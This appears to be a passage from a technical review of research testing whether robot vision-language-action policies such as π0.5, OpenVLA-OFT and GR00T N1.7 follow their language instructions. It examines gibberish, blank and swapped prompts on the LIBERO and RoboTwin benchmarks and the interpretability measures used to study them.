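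Action distance can detect such changes, and it needs only recorded images, so researchers can make thousands of comparisons without running a robot. But it measures only the size of a change, not whether the change is an improvement. Suppose every motor speed in the endoscope's plan should be 10. If an altered prompt raises them all to 19, the tip bends the right way too fast, and the distance is about 57. The distance is also about 57 if the speeds should be 4.5 and the prompt changes them all to −4.5, which bends the tip the wrong way.

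Jiang and colleagues found this problem in GR00T N1.7. When they swapped the object named in an instruction for another in the scene, the actions predicted inside the model changed. Yet on LIBERO Object the robot went for the original object in 96.5% of trials and for the newly requested one in 1.3%. They note that their measure of deviation does not show whether the change is towards the requested target.

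It is also hard to know what counts as a large distance. Ng and colleagues used one sample of noise for the whole test, and they don't report how far apart two predictions would be under the same instruction with different noise. Jang, Choi and colleagues measured exactly that for their policies. They gave a policy the same instruction ten times in each of 50 starting scenes, compared every pair of predictions, and took the distance that 95% of the pairs fell below as a threshold. For a version of GR00T N1.7 that they had trained themselves, the threshold was 1.18. The typical distance between the predictions for a proper instruction and a blank one was 2.67, well above it, while for "xxx" and a blank it was only 0.18. (They scaled their distances differently, so these numbers are not comparable with the endoscope's.)

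A distance below such a threshold doesn't prove that a policy ignores language either. The same researchers found that for 22% of proper instructions, π0.5's first prediction was within the threshold distance of its prediction for a blank instruction, although the policy succeeded in 96% of episodes with those instructions. These cases were concentrated in three tasks, including the one π0.5 most often does when its instruction is blank. A policy can follow an instruction without changing its actions if it would have done that task anyway.

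A paraphrase is another useful baseline because it changes the words but not the request. *UniLAP* (2026) presents a robot policy that first plans in a compressed code for movement, and compares its plans under altered instructions across 32 images and four noise samples. Changing the verb or the location, or removing the instruction, altered the plan more than a paraphrase did, but changing the object did not. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the plan encodes the action and location rather than the wording. But the object is also part of the request, and a policy that plans almost the same movement for a different object may well pick up the wrong one.

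To tell whether a change in movement is correct, one has to compare the movement with the instruction. *LA4VLA* (2026) tested a policy on pairs of opposite instructions and checked whether each predicted movement ended on the requested side. It almost always did with the usual images, but with images that didn't belong with the instructions, the movements for opposite instructions no longer ended in clearly different places.

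Ng and colleagues could have run a similar check on their data. For the correct instructions, they report how often the predicted motor directions matched those in the human demonstration. The match rate for finding the nodule was 95.6% over the full second of movement. They don't report this rate for the altered prompts. On the nodule task, where the altered prompt asked for the right target, the rate would have shown whether a distance of 58.1 meant that the endoscope was turning the wrong way or only bending at a different speed.

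## Gibberish and blank instructions in the LIBERO robot benchmark

In October 2025, two groups used LIBERO to argue that VLA models largely ignore their instructions. Zhou and colleagues tested gibberish instructions in LIBERO-PRO, and Fei and colleagues tested blank ones in LIBERO-Plus. Their most striking results come from the Object suite, where the layout already identifies the task. In September 2026, Xie and Alanwar published a more systematic experiment on three of the LIBERO suites. The main policy they tested followed nearly every instruction in the Goal suite and almost none in the Object suite.

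### Gibberish in LIBERO-PRO

Zhou and colleagues compared a robot arm's path on its usual task with its path after each of four changes: replacing the target object with an unrelated one, moving it, removing it, or turning the instruction into gibberish. The arm followed nearly the same path every time. They conclude that scores above 90% on LIBERO come from memorised movements, and write that the outputs of VLA models in general stay the same when the instruction is corrupted.

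For gibberish, the only evidence for that generalisation is a qualitative demonstration on one Object task, fetching the salad dressing. The researchers measured success rates for several other changes but not for this one, and the demonstration can't show whether models would react the same way in Goal.

The arm made the same movement even when the target was removed, so the policy seems to have learned one movement for the scene as a whole rather than how to find the target by sight.

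The success rates that Zhou and colleagues did measure suggest that models use language in Goal. Among other models, they tested OpenVLA, an openly available VLA model pretrained on more than 970,000 robot recordings. They reworded each instruction, for example from "pick up the bottle" to "grab the bottle", and ran 50 episodes per task. On at least nine of the ten Goal tasks, OpenVLA succeeded in 88–100% of episodes. A policy that ignored the text would have been right about one time in ten, so OpenVLA must have been using the reworded instructions. Zhou and colleagues attribute this robustness to overfitting. They may be right that recognising ten familiar requests in slightly different words takes little understanding, but it still requires using the text.

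OpenVLA could tell its ten training tasks apart by their instructions, but it did badly on redesigned tasks that asked for a different object or action, with the success predicate changed to match. All the objects and actions had appeared somewhere in training. On at least nine of the redesigned Goal tasks, OpenVLA and π0, an older relative of π0.5, never succeeded, and π0.5 rarely succeeded in more than one or two episodes in 50.

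Tests that move objects are harder to interpret, because a robot that reaches for the wrong spot has not necessarily ignored its instruction. In one LIBERO-PRO test, the requested object trades places with another object and the instruction stays the same. Robots often go to the old location. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) points out that the policy may associate that location with the scene, or with the instruction, having learned that "ketchup" means reaching to a certain spot. To separate these causes, the researchers kept the scene the same and asked for a different object in it. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA went to the location from the scene's original task. A policy that had memorised a location for each instruction, which the researchers call an "instruction shortcut", would have gone to where the newly requested object stood in training.

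### Blank instructions and new targets in LIBERO-Plus

In a preprint, Fei and colleagues gave blank instructions to OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that predicts several steps of movement at once, in all four suites. Its success rate hardly changed on Object, and they mention a significant drop only on Long. They conclude that the model behaves as if it mapped images directly to actions.

That account must be incomplete, because even a very skilled policy would complete only about 10% of Goal episodes without an instruction. Xie and Alanwar write that the model in this experiment lost most of its success on Goal.

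Most of Long's tasks can be identified from the scene alone. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) analyzes LIBERO's task files and finds that Long's ten tasks take place in nine scenes. Only one scene, a living room, has two tasks, and there the instruction determines which two objects go in the basket. A policy that doesn't receive the instruction could complete nine of the ten tasks by always doing the same one in that living room. The image-only policy that Lian and colleagues trained came close to this 90% limit. Missing information can therefore explain a loss of only about ten points on Long. Any further loss comes from how OpenVLA-OFT reacts to an empty instruction.

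Fei and colleagues also changed the target object in both the instruction and the success predicate, without changing the scene. Success fell almost to zero, most dramatically for OpenVLA-OFT. In all five example episodes they published, the robot did the original task. It fetched the alphabet soup when asked for butter, for example, and the cream cheese when asked for milk. Doing the original task despite a new instruction is much better evidence of ignoring instructions than succeeding with a blank prompt. But they ran this test on the Object suite, which they say they chose because the mismatch between actions and instructions was most pronounced there, so we can't infer how the models would respond to a new target in the Goal suite.

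Their results for reworded instructions do cover all the suites. A language model rewrote the instructions by adding distracting context, describing objects indirectly, or making the request require more reasoning. One indirect version of "push the plate to the front of the stove" begins "propel the flat surface used for holding food". The table gives success rates for four of the ten models in the main comparison.

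| Model | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, one policy per suite | 80.5% | 99.0% | 53.2% | 87.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one policy for all suites | 92.7% | 98.5% | 47.6% | 88.3% |
| π0 | 58.8% | 70.0% | 39.3% | 68.4% |
| π0-FAST | 84.2% | 71.5% | 47.3% | 43.6% |

Seven of the ten models did worst on Goal, as one would expect if misreading an instruction matters mainly where the scene doesn't make the task clear. Fei and colleagues based their suspicion that models don't use language on an average over the four suites, which hides this difference.

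OpenVLA-OFT's 53.2% on Goal also shows that it uses language at least some of the time, since a model that ignored language would have scored about 10%. The gap between suites remained after further training on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, some with reworded instructions. The model trained on all suites then reached 100% on Object but only 55.1% on Goal.

The exact percentages need some care, partly because the researchers removed test cases that all or most models solved, which lowers the scores. Some rewrites are also confusing in Goal but wouldn't be elsewhere. One version of the plate instruction begins "before turning on the burner", and turning on the stove is another task in the same scene. A robot that acts on the wrong half of that sentence has misunderstood the instruction rather than ignored it.

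Fei and colleagues wrote in the preprint's abstract that models "tend to ignore language instructions completely", but they left this out of the abstract of the version published in 2026. On their project page, they still conclude that current VLA models "largely ignore language instructions", although they describe the blank-instruction result as a finding about "some models". The narrower claim, about some models, fits the data better.

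### How Xie and Alanwar separated the scene from the instruction

Xie and Alanwar ran 21,350 episodes with OpenVLA-OFT. They used the published policies trained separately on the Goal, Object and Spatial suites, and another trained on all four suites.

For each task, LIBERO supplies 50 starting states that specify where everything is when an episode begins. The researchers used the first five or ten in every condition so that the layouts stayed the same when the text changed. In the swapped episodes, they took a starting state from one task and gave the robot the instruction for another task that it could do in the same scene. For example, the robot might start from a state for "put the wine bottle on the rack" and be told to turn on the stove.

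Each Goal task has nine possible swaps. Ten tasks with five starting states each give 10 × 9 × 5 = 450 swapped episodes for each version of the text. Each Object task has five swaps, one for each of the other objects in the scene. Spatial has none because all its tasks share one goal, so the researchers could only degrade the correct instruction.

They used six versions of every instruction:

- the original sentence
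- a paraphrase
- the sentence with 30% of its words deleted
- its content words only
- gibberish, made by replacing the letters at random
- an empty string

Across the intermediate versions, a gradual decline in performance as words are removed suggests that the policy was using those words.

An episode ended when the robot completed any task, even if it was neither the original task nor the requested one, or when time ran out. The researchers recorded which task the robot completed, so they could distinguish a robot that did the wrong task competently from one that did nothing useful.

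### Instructions obeyed in Goal and ignored in Object

In Goal, the instruction and the starting state came from different tasks, but the robot nearly always did what the instruction asked. The table gives the share of swapped episodes in which the robot completed the requested task. It includes results for π0.5, which Xie and Alanwar tested the same way.

| Text of the swapped instruction | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
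|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 97% | 97% |
| Paraphrase | 97% | 96% |
| Content words only | 74% | 82% |
| 30% of words deleted | 67% | 77% |
| Gibberish or blank | 10–13% | 7–12% |

Success rates declined as the instructions lost information. Some of that decline may be unavoidable, because deleting "stove" from "put the bowl on the stove" leaves an instruction that fits several tasks.

The researchers also blurred the camera images in Goal. Under heavy blur, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate with the original instruction fell from 97% to 11%, and its success rate with the degraded instructions fell by the same proportion. The policy needed the instruction to choose a task and the images to carry it out.

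In the Object suite, when the instruction was swapped for an ordinary sentence naming another object in view, the policy trained on that suite completed the requested task in 0–1% of episodes and the scene's usual task in 97–100%. With gibberish and blank instructions, success stayed at 97–100%. This confirms, with hundreds of episodes and a valid swap for comparison, what Zhou and colleagues illustrated with the salad dressing.

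### The default task

Xie and Alanwar checked every task's predicate and found that when the instruction was unreadable, the policy carried out a single default task, either turning on the stove or putting the bowl on the stove. It completed the requested task only when that happened to be the default. This explains the 10–13% success rate in Goal without assuming that the policy recovered any meaning from the scrambled letters.

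A policy that always performs the same task, such as turning on the stove, would score 10% regardless of the instruction. There are 10 × 9 = 90 ways to pair a starting task with a different requested task, and turning on the stove is the requested task in nine of them. The policy would also score 10% without swaps, because turning on the stove is the correct task in one scene out of ten. The observed 13% is within sampling error of 10%.

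In blank episodes, the robot receives the same empty string whichever task the researchers assigned, so the swap exists only in their records. OpenVLA-OFT doesn't use random noise to choose its movements, so the nine blank runs from each starting state are nearly identical. The 450 blank episodes therefore provide much less independent evidence than 450 episodes normally would. This hardly affects the conclusion, because the policy also did the same thing across starting states.

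A policy that picked one of the ten tasks at random would also score 10%, so the success rate for the requested task can't distinguish that failure from a fixed default. The fixed default is somewhat surprising. LIBERO has 50 demonstrations of each task, so no Goal task is much more common than the others. If unreadable text simply left a policy with the range of behaviour it had seen in the scene, the policy should do each task about equally often. OpenVLA-OFT might settle on one task because it always outputs a single best guess, but π0.5 starts from random noise and also had one default task. Unreadable text apparently works more like an accidental request for a particular task than like a missing instruction.

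A policy's default task can badly mislead anyone who tests only a few tasks. If the researchers had used only the stove task, a policy that turns on the stove by default would have kept succeeding under gibberish, and they might have concluded that it ignored language. The same policy in the same scene would have mostly failed if they had used only the wine bottle task, and they might then have concluded that it depended heavily on language.

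### The intermediate result in Spatial

Spatial's instructions are as redundant as Object's, but the policy trained on Spatial succeeded in only 61–64% of episodes when the instructions were unreadable. Xie and Alanwar describe an all-or-nothing pattern, in which the policy still completed some tasks almost every time but never completed others.

The image-only policy of Lian and colleagues reached 90.2% on Spatial, so the images contain enough information to do better than this. The policy trained with instructions had therefore come to rely on the instructions for roughly four tasks in ten, although it could have learned to recognise most of those tasks from the images alone.

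With unreadable text, the policy trained on all four suites succeeded in 82–86% of Spatial trials, compared with 61–64% for the policy trained only on Spatial. Given the all-or-nothing pattern, this difference may reflect only about two tasks out of ten. In the other suites it behaved much like the separate policies, completing the requested task in 98% of readable swaps in Goal and 0% in Object. This rules out the simple explanation that Goal and Object differed because the policy trained only on Object had never learned to read instructions.

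### π0.5 and conflicting instructions

Xie and Alanwar then ran 5,400 episodes with a public version of π0.5 trained on LIBERO. The model behaved like OpenVLA-OFT in LIBERO's Goal suite but not in the Object suite.

| Test | OpenVLA-OFT, separate policies | OpenVLA-OFT, all suites | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object, readable swap: requested task done | 0–1% | 0% | 28% |
| Object, unreadable text: usual task done | 97–100% | 100% | 62–72% |
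| Spatial, unreadable text: usual task done | 61–64% | 82–86% | 76–79% |

When the instruction named a different object in an Object scene, π0.5 fetched the requested object in 28% of episodes, the usual one in 30%, and neither in 42%. This split was the same for every scene. Layout and task were linked just as closely in π0.5's Object training data as in OpenVLA-OFT's, but π0.5 didn't learn to ignore the instruction.

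The researchers interpret this as a redundant cue that still influences the policy and makes it fail two fifths of its episodes when the cue conflicts with the layout. That is plausible, but "neither" covers many different failures. The robot might have hesitated between two objects, dropped the right one, or reached for a remembered location, as in the instruction shortcut that *Seeing Is Not Reaching* describes. π0.5 also failed to do the usual task in 28–38% of Object episodes when the text was unreadable and so named no competing object. Some of the 42% may therefore have failed because an unfamiliar pairing of text and scene disrupted the policy's movements, not because two recognised tasks conflicted.

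π0.5 still did the usual task in 62–72% of Object episodes with unreadable text, but in only 30% when a readable prompt asked for something else. The readable text therefore had a large effect, even though it often failed to produce the requested result. From the nonsense-prompt score alone, one might conclude that the policy mostly ignores language.

Xie and Alanwar attribute the difference between the two policies to their training, but the comparison can't isolate training because π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT also differ in their underlying vision-language models and in how they generate movements. The comparison does show that the data's redundancy alone isn't enough to predict how a policy will respond to a conflicting instruction.

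### Painting the task into the image

Comparing suites can't prove that redundancy causes a policy to ignore language, because the suites differ in other ways. Xie and Alanwar therefore tried to create redundancy artificially in the Goal demonstrations, where only the instruction identifies the task. They painted a square in the top-left corner of every image from the fixed camera, using a different colour for each of the ten tasks. A policy could then identify the task from the square without reading the instruction, much as it can from the layout in Object.

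They trained one copy of OpenVLA on these images with the OpenVLA-OFT method and a second copy on the same demonstrations without squares. If redundancy alone made policies ignore language, the copy trained with squares should have followed the square when it conflicted with the instruction.

The policy trained with squares followed the instruction and seems never to have learned what the squares meant. With the scene's usual square in view and a readable instruction for another task, it did the requested task in 92% of episodes, compared with 93% for the copy trained without squares. When the text was unreadable, only the square identified the task, and the policy did the matching task in just 7–8% of episodes, compared with 3–6% for the other copy. Removing the square, or changing it to match the instruction, altered the results by at most five percentage points.

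Xie and Alanwar attribute this to OpenVLA's pretraining, which had already taught the model to connect instructions with actions. They argue that it therefore quickly learned to predict the demonstrated actions from the instructions, and learning to use the squares could improve those predictions only a little. They compare this to the Stroop effect, in which fluent readers are slow to name the ink colour of the word "red" printed in green, while children who can't yet read are not slowed.

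The explanation is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The square covered 1/64 of the image and appeared in only one of the policy's two camera views. Training lasted about 15,000 steps and adjusted only a small set of weights added to the model, so the policy might have failed to learn the squares even without instructions to rely on. Training another policy on the painted images with the instructions hidden, as Lian and colleagues did with ordinary images, could have tested this. If that policy had learned to do the right task in Goal, the squares would have been learnable, and the instructions would be the likely reason the original policy didn't learn them. If it had stayed near 10%, the squares would have been too hard to use.

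The head-start explanation also has to cover Object, where OpenVLA followed the layout despite having the same pretraining with instructions. Xie and Alanwar suggest it did so because the part of the model that processes images already represented the layout well. They have no separate measure of which cue has the larger head start, so for now the idea can explain each result only after the fact.

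### How much redundancy explains

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the choice of suite. The gibberish demonstration in LIBERO-PRO and the changed targets in LIBERO-Plus both used the Object suite, where OpenVLA-OFT ignores its instructions. The same kind of policy does use them in the Goal suite. This contrast fits well with the Bayesian account of redundancy, in which an instruction adds nothing to what the scene already reveals.

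Redundancy doesn't explain the failures on new tasks. In the Goal suite, π0.5 completed 97% of swapped requests when they came from its training tasks, but almost none of the tasks that Zhou and colleagues redesigned. Hou and Zhao likewise found that policies fail when they receive new kinds of requests in a familiar layout. In those cases a policy may process the request but be unable to connect it with a suitable movement. A nonsense prompt can't detect this problem, because the policy's success rate would collapse under gibberish just as it would for a policy that followed every request correctly.

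A policy can't succeed 97% of the time in Goal without using its instructions, because the tasks there require them. But policies don't always ignore instructions that are redundant. OpenVLA-OFT ignored them in Object but partly relied on them in Spatial, π0.5 gave them some weight in both, and the policy trained with painted squares followed them almost perfectly.

Xie and Alanwar acknowledge that their evidence for redundancy as a cause is a correlation across three suites. Other differences between the suites could contribute, such as how much the instructions vary. Object instructions differ only in the name of the object, while Goal instructions also differ in the action and the destination. A swap in Object therefore changes less of the text, which might make it easier for a policy to miss. This could explain part of the failure to follow readable swaps in Object, but not why gibberish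 had no effect there.

A more direct test would train the same model twice on the same objects, movements and sentences, once with each layout always paired with one task and once with each layout paired with several. If only the first policy ignored a swapped instruction, the most likely cause would be that the layout had made its training instructions redundant. The painted squares were an attempt at such a comparison, but they added a new cue that the policy didn't learn, so the experiment never produced a policy that could have relied on the image instead of the words.

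## Randomly generated sentences given to four robot policies

A single nonsense sentence might be unusually harmless or disruptive. Jiang and colleagues reduced this risk by generating their sentences at random. They also asked the same policies for a different object in the same scene, which lets readers compare instruction sensitivity with instruction following.

### The policies and benchmarks

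Two of the four policies, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, are VLA models. The other two, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, are world-action models, which learn to predict how the scene will change as well as what the robot should do. According to the tutorial *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026), researchers commonly build world-action models by adapting a pretrained video-generation model with robot recordings. LingBot-VA learns to predict future frames and actions together. FastWAM predicts video during training but outputs only actions at test time.

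Jiang and colleagues ran all four policies on the LIBERO suites and on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark of 50 tasks for a two-armed robot. RoboTwin has a clean setting and a randomized one, which varies textures, clutter, lighting, table height and camera position. They ran 100 episodes of each RoboTwin task, or 5,000 in all, for each version of the text. Starting states and time limits were the same for every version, and the score was always success on the original task.

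### Ten templates and 99 nouns

The researchers made each random sentence by picking one of ten templates and filling its gaps with words from lists of 99 nouns, ten verbs and ten adjectives. The first template could produce "The purple whale is resting next to the umbrella". The researchers didn't filter the results for grammar, meaning or relevance to the scene.

One of this procedure's two flaws is that some of the random sentences are still instructions. Three of the templates are commands, and a fourth begins "The robot should". A robot that has neither a lamp nor a rusty key can't carry out "Move the lamp towards the rusty key", but the sentence is still an instruction to do something other than the original task. If the robot then fails at the original task, the cause could be confusion or an attempt to follow the new instruction.

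The noun list also includes "milk" and "soup", and a carton of milk and a can of alphabet soup each appear in six of the ten LIBERO Object scenes. In four of the scenes, a robot could carry out "Find the tiny milk and bring it to the soup". But each template has only one to three gaps for nouns, so about 5% of sentences contain either word. Adding "orange" and "salad", which could suggest the orange juice and the salad dressing, raises the figure to about 9%. Accidental references to the scene are therefore too rare to explain large changes in success. The commands are a bigger concern because they make up about four in ten sentences, and the researchers don't report results for them separately.

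A milder test, called "random noun", kept the instruction but replaced its objects with nouns from the same list. The program identified objects in LIBERO instructions by searching for 45 words, which don't include "milk", "soup", "ketchup", "juice" or "dressing". In five of the ten Object tasks, it therefore replaced only "basket" and left the target's name in place. The 45 words don't include "stove" either, so the Goal instruction "turn on the stove" didn't change at all. This test measures the effect of replacing some of an instruction's nouns, but it isn't a nonsense-prompt control.

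### How far success fell

Each cell of the table gives the success rate, in percent, with the original instruction, with random nouns and with a random sentence.

| Setting | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 | FastWAM | LingBot-VA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO Spatial | 98.8 / 99.0 / 66.4 | 97.7 / 96.6 / 53.2 | 98.2 / 73.6 / 37.4 | 98.5 / 90.4 / 75.2 |
| LIBERO Object | 98.2 / 96.6 / 64.9 | 98.5 / 94.4 / 52.8 | 100.0 / 92.6 / 87.0 | 99.6 / 83.4 / 49.2 |
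| LIBERO Goal | 98.0 / 81.5 / 11.7 | 97.5 / 75.2 / 4.0 | 97.0 / 49.0 / 4.8 | 97.2 / 61.4 / 12.0 |
| LIBERO Long | 92.4 / 94.2 / 78.6 | 94.4 / 87.4 / 59.6 | 95.2 / 82.2 / 47.6 | 98.5 / 89.6 / 79.8 |
| RoboTwin, clean | 72.8 / 60.3 / 48.9 | 69.5 / 58.2 / 48.4 | 91.9 / 81.6 / 51.0 | 92.9 / 82.6 / 59.6 |
| RoboTwin, randomized | 71.3 / 56.1 / 47.0 | 67.4 / 48.9 / 42.1 | 91.8 / 76.6 / 38.8 | 91.6 / 76.4 / 48.6 |

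Jiang and colleagues print a second number beside each success rate, which is easy to mistake for a drop in percentage points. It is the relative drop,

(original rate − new rate) / original rate.

On Spatial, π0.5's success rate fell from 98.8% to 66.4%, a drop of 32.4 percentage points, or 32.8% in relative terms. The two figures are close because the original rate was nearly 100%. In the clean RoboTwin setting, its success rate fell from 72.8% to 48.9%, again a relative drop of about 33%, but only 23.9 points. The point drop measures the net loss in successes as a share of all episodes, while the relative drop measures it as a share of the policy's usual successes.

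Random sentences lowered success for every policy in every setting. The losses were largest in Goal, where a policy can't identify the task from the scene. π0.5 and LingBot-VA scored near the 10% that a policy would get by always doing one default task. GR00T N1.7 and FastWAM scored below 5%, so they can't have been reliably completing one default task.

On Spatial, Object and Long, a policy can mostly tell the task from the images, as the image-only policy of Lian and colleagues showed. The losses there come from how a policy trained with instructions reacts to strange text, which varied widely between policies. FastWAM lost 13 points on Object and 61 on Spatial, while LingBot-VA lost 50 on Object and 23 on Spatial. So neither a suite's layout nor the choice between a VLA model and a world-action model determines how much a given policy loses.

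The RoboTwin results suggest that familiar scenes help a policy succeed without a correct instruction. The two world-action models did about as well in the randomized setting as in the clean one when given the correct instruction, but 11 to 12 points worse when given a random sentence. Clutter and changed surroundings probably make the task harder to recognise from the images, though the drop might also come from combining unfamiliar scenes with unfamiliar text.

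### Asking for another object in the same scene

Random sentences can halve a policy's success, which suggests that the policy follows its instructions. Jiang and colleagues tested this in LIBERO Object by changing only the name of the target, for example from ketchup to milk. The new target was always visible and within reach, and all the objects had appeared in training. They recorded which object the robot made a committed attempt to reach or handle, and whether it completed the task with that object.

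| Policy | Went for the original object | Completed the original task | Completed the requested task | Original-task success with a random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 86.5% | 69.5% | 11.5% | 64.9% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 96.5% | 90.9% | 0.5% | 52.8% |
| FastWAM | 98.3% | 95.0% | 0.0% | 87.0% |
| LingBot-VA | 96.3% | 84.4% | 1.3% | 49.2% |

A policy can perform worse when given nonsense and still fail to follow a valid new instruction. GR00T N1.7 is the clearest example. A random sentence cut its success on the original task from 98.5% to 52.8%, so the text did affect its behavior. But when a proper sentence asked for a different object, it completed the original task 90.9% of the time and the requested one 0.5% of the time.

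For all four policies, a request for the wrong object disrupted the original task less than a meaningless sentence did. The two would have had the same effect if the policies ignored text, and the request for another object should have ended nearly all work on the original task if they followed instructions. A likely explanation is that the changed request still resembles a training instruction. Changing "ketchup" to "milk" alters one word in ten, and both words are familiar, whereas "The purple whale is resting next to the umbrella" resembles nothing in training. The drop in performance on nonsense prompts may then mostly measure how unfamiliar the text is, since unfamiliar text can disrupt a policy even if it hasn't learned what familiar instructions mean.

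These results don't show that the policies never follow instructions, because Object is the suite where the task is easiest to infer from the layout. Results in Goal might have been very different, as they were for π0.5 when Xie and Alanwar swapped Goal instructions. However, the researchers also repeated the random-sentence test on real robots and found the same preference for the usual object.

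The π0.5 results are less settled than the others. In Xie and Alanwar's version of the test, π0.5 fetched the requested object about as often as the usual one. Both groups used versions of π0.5 trained on LIBERO, so results for one version may not hold for another. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, the instruction redirected the arm on five Object tasks with a changed target, but π models tended to go to where the requested object had stood in training instead of where it was in the image. If another object now stands near that place, an observer could record the movement as an attempt to reach that object.

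OpenVLA-OFT ignores its instructions on Object. *Ground, Guide, Act* (2026) reports that it lifted the original object in 90% of episodes when the instruction was blank and in 94% when the instruction asked for a new target. Unlike GR00T N1.7, it was neither disturbed nor redirected by these changes.

A world-action model can abandon a movement that the scene suggests. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) changed the requested object while the robot's hand was already close to the previous one. The arm briefly continued towards the old object, then turned and grasped the new one. Earlier, weaker versions of the model had often carried on with the old action. These are demonstrations rather than success rates.

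Recording which object a robot goes for, separately from whether it finishes the task, also helps with subtler changes of wording. *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion* (2026) examined two tasks in which one word, the name of a landmark, tells GR00T N1.7 which of two bowls to pick up. The researchers replaced that word with an unfamiliar synonym or a made-up word. They concluded that meaning affected the choice only if the synonym sent the arm to the right bowl, the made-up word rarely did, and a synonym for the other landmark sent the arm to the other bowl. By this standard, some meaning affected the choice even when the robot didn't finish the task, which a success rate alone would not have shown.

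### Reading action predictions layer by layer

Jiang and colleagues then looked inside the policies to find where the changed instruction was lost. Their first tool, the action lens, tests whether the text affects the robot's plan while the model is still computing it.

All four policies build an action from random noise in several rounds, called denoising steps, and each round passes through many layers. π0.5 uses ten rounds of 18 layers. The researchers took the internal values after each layer and applied the model's own final output operations to them, as if the computation had ended there. This gives a provisional action â for each layer l and step s. They compared it with the provisional action under the original instruction:

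D = (1/d) · ‖ â(new text) − â(original text) ‖²,

where d is the number of values in the action. The images, robot state and starting noise stayed the same, so any difference came from the text.

In all four models, random sentences changed the provisional actions most, naming another visible object changed them less, and naming an absent object changed them least. The differences generally grew in later rounds. These changes rule out the simplest explanation for the failures, that the new text has no effect on the action computation. But D, like the action distances in the endoscope test, measures only the size of a change. The analysis also covers only one successful episode per model, with one fixed text of each kind, so the ranking might change with other words. The early readings are hard to interpret because the models never learned to produce usable actions from their early layers.

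Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, used a more direct method called activation patching. They ran a model with an altered instruction, replaced the internal values at one layer with those from a run with the correct instruction, and measured how much the error against the human demonstration changed. If the error changes, that layer carried information about the instruction that affects the action. They applied this method and a faster approximation of it to steps from LIBERO Long.

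In GR00T N1.7, where the two methods agreed closely, naming an object that wasn't in the scene had about the same effect as using a synonym. Reversing a direction, such as changing "left" to "right", had some of the largest effects. If a scene has a left plate and a right plate, the reversed instruction validly asks for a different placement, so a large change might be correct. But Wulff and Cangelosi compared every prediction with the original demonstration, so, as they note, their results show only that language influences the action, not that the model interprets the instruction correctly.

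### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some fact from a model's internal values, without changing the model. If it succeeds, those values contain the fact in an easily readable form. Jiang and colleagues paired each of the ten Object scenes with six instructions, one per object, and averaged the internal values at the positions of the instruction's words. A probe trained on these averages identified the requested object almost perfectly in both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, so both models had retained the name of the new target.

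Recovering the name is an easy test, because all the instructions follow the pattern "pick up the … and place it in the basket" and the probe uses values computed at the positions where the name was entered. Probing the positions where the model computes its actions would have been more informative.

A second probe identified the scene from the same averages, even though the text doesn't reveal it. In the real-robot version, all six scenes used the same six instructions. Information from the images must therefore have mixed with the representation of the words.

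Decoding a fact from a model doesn't show that the model uses it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) shows this for image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the positions of the objects, but changing the values there didn't alter the model's answer. In the middle layers, the same kind of change did alter the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) found variables that stayed decodable even though removing them had almost no effect on behaviour. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their probes rule out a complete loss of the target's name but can't locate the failure.

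### How much the instruction contributes

The third measure estimates how much of what enters the action computation comes from the instruction. Attention lets the part of the model that produces actions draw on other positions, such as image patches and words. Each position supplies a vector, multiplied by an attention weight. Jiang and colleagues added up these weighted vectors over all layers to get a total e(i, j) from source position j to action position i, and computed the share

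s(i, j) = ‖e(i, j)‖ / Σₖ ‖e(i, k)‖.

The instruction's contribution is the sum of its words' shares. For π0.5, it was 26–28% on LIBERO, 9.7% on the real robot and about 1.7% on RoboTwin. For GR00T N1.7, it was 18–23% on LIBERO, 13.5% on the real robot and about 12% on RoboTwin. Images or the robot's own state contributed more.

The researchers conclude that instructions contribute weakly to action generation, but the measured shares are a poor guide to how much the instruction matters for behaviour. The instruction's share for π0.5 was about 15 times higher on LIBERO than on RoboTwin, yet a random sentence lowered its score by 14 points on LIBERO Long and by 24 in both RoboTwin settings. Even a small contribution can determine which of two objects the policy chooses, and a large one may contain no information that distinguishes them. The measure also counts only the direct influence of the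 words on the actions. If the model has already mixed the instruction into its representation of the image, that influence counts as visual.

They also compared π0.5's representations of instructions before and after training on robot data. Using a method that breaks the representations into 12 shared components, they measured how much of each component's variation the requested object and the scene each explained. In nearly every layer they analysed, all 12 components became more closely tied to the scene and less to the object. This would be expected from training data that pairs each scene with one task. But the finding is a correlation, as the researchers acknowledge, and doesn't prove that the change makes the robot pick up the wrong thing.

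### Prompt information that is present but little used

Grant, Zhao and Wang argued in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (March 2026) that VLA models encode their prompts but use them only when the scene leaves the goal unclear. They tested five models, mainly in simulation. A linear probe identified, with over 99% accuracy, which category of prompt a model had received, such as the correct instruction, a blank, a negated instruction or a command about speed. These categories differ in obvious ways, so a probe could do well by detecting an empty string or the word "don't", even if the model had not encoded what the prompt meant.

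Their behavioural results support part of the claim. When they told π0.5 not to do a task, it completed the task in 29 of 30 episodes, compared with 26 of 30 under the ordinary instruction, so it was evidently not responding to the negation. With a blank instruction, π0.5 succeeded in 31.6% of Object episodes and 5.8% of Goal episodes. The other models with results for both suites also did far better on Object.

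The size of the effect varied widely between models, however. On Object, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 96% of episodes with a blank instruction, X-VLA in 60%, and SmolVLA in none of 500. SmolVLA succeeded in 89.2% with the correct instruction, so it needed the prompt even though the Object scenes alone identify the task. Grant and colleagues therefore limit the claim in their abstract to four of the five models.

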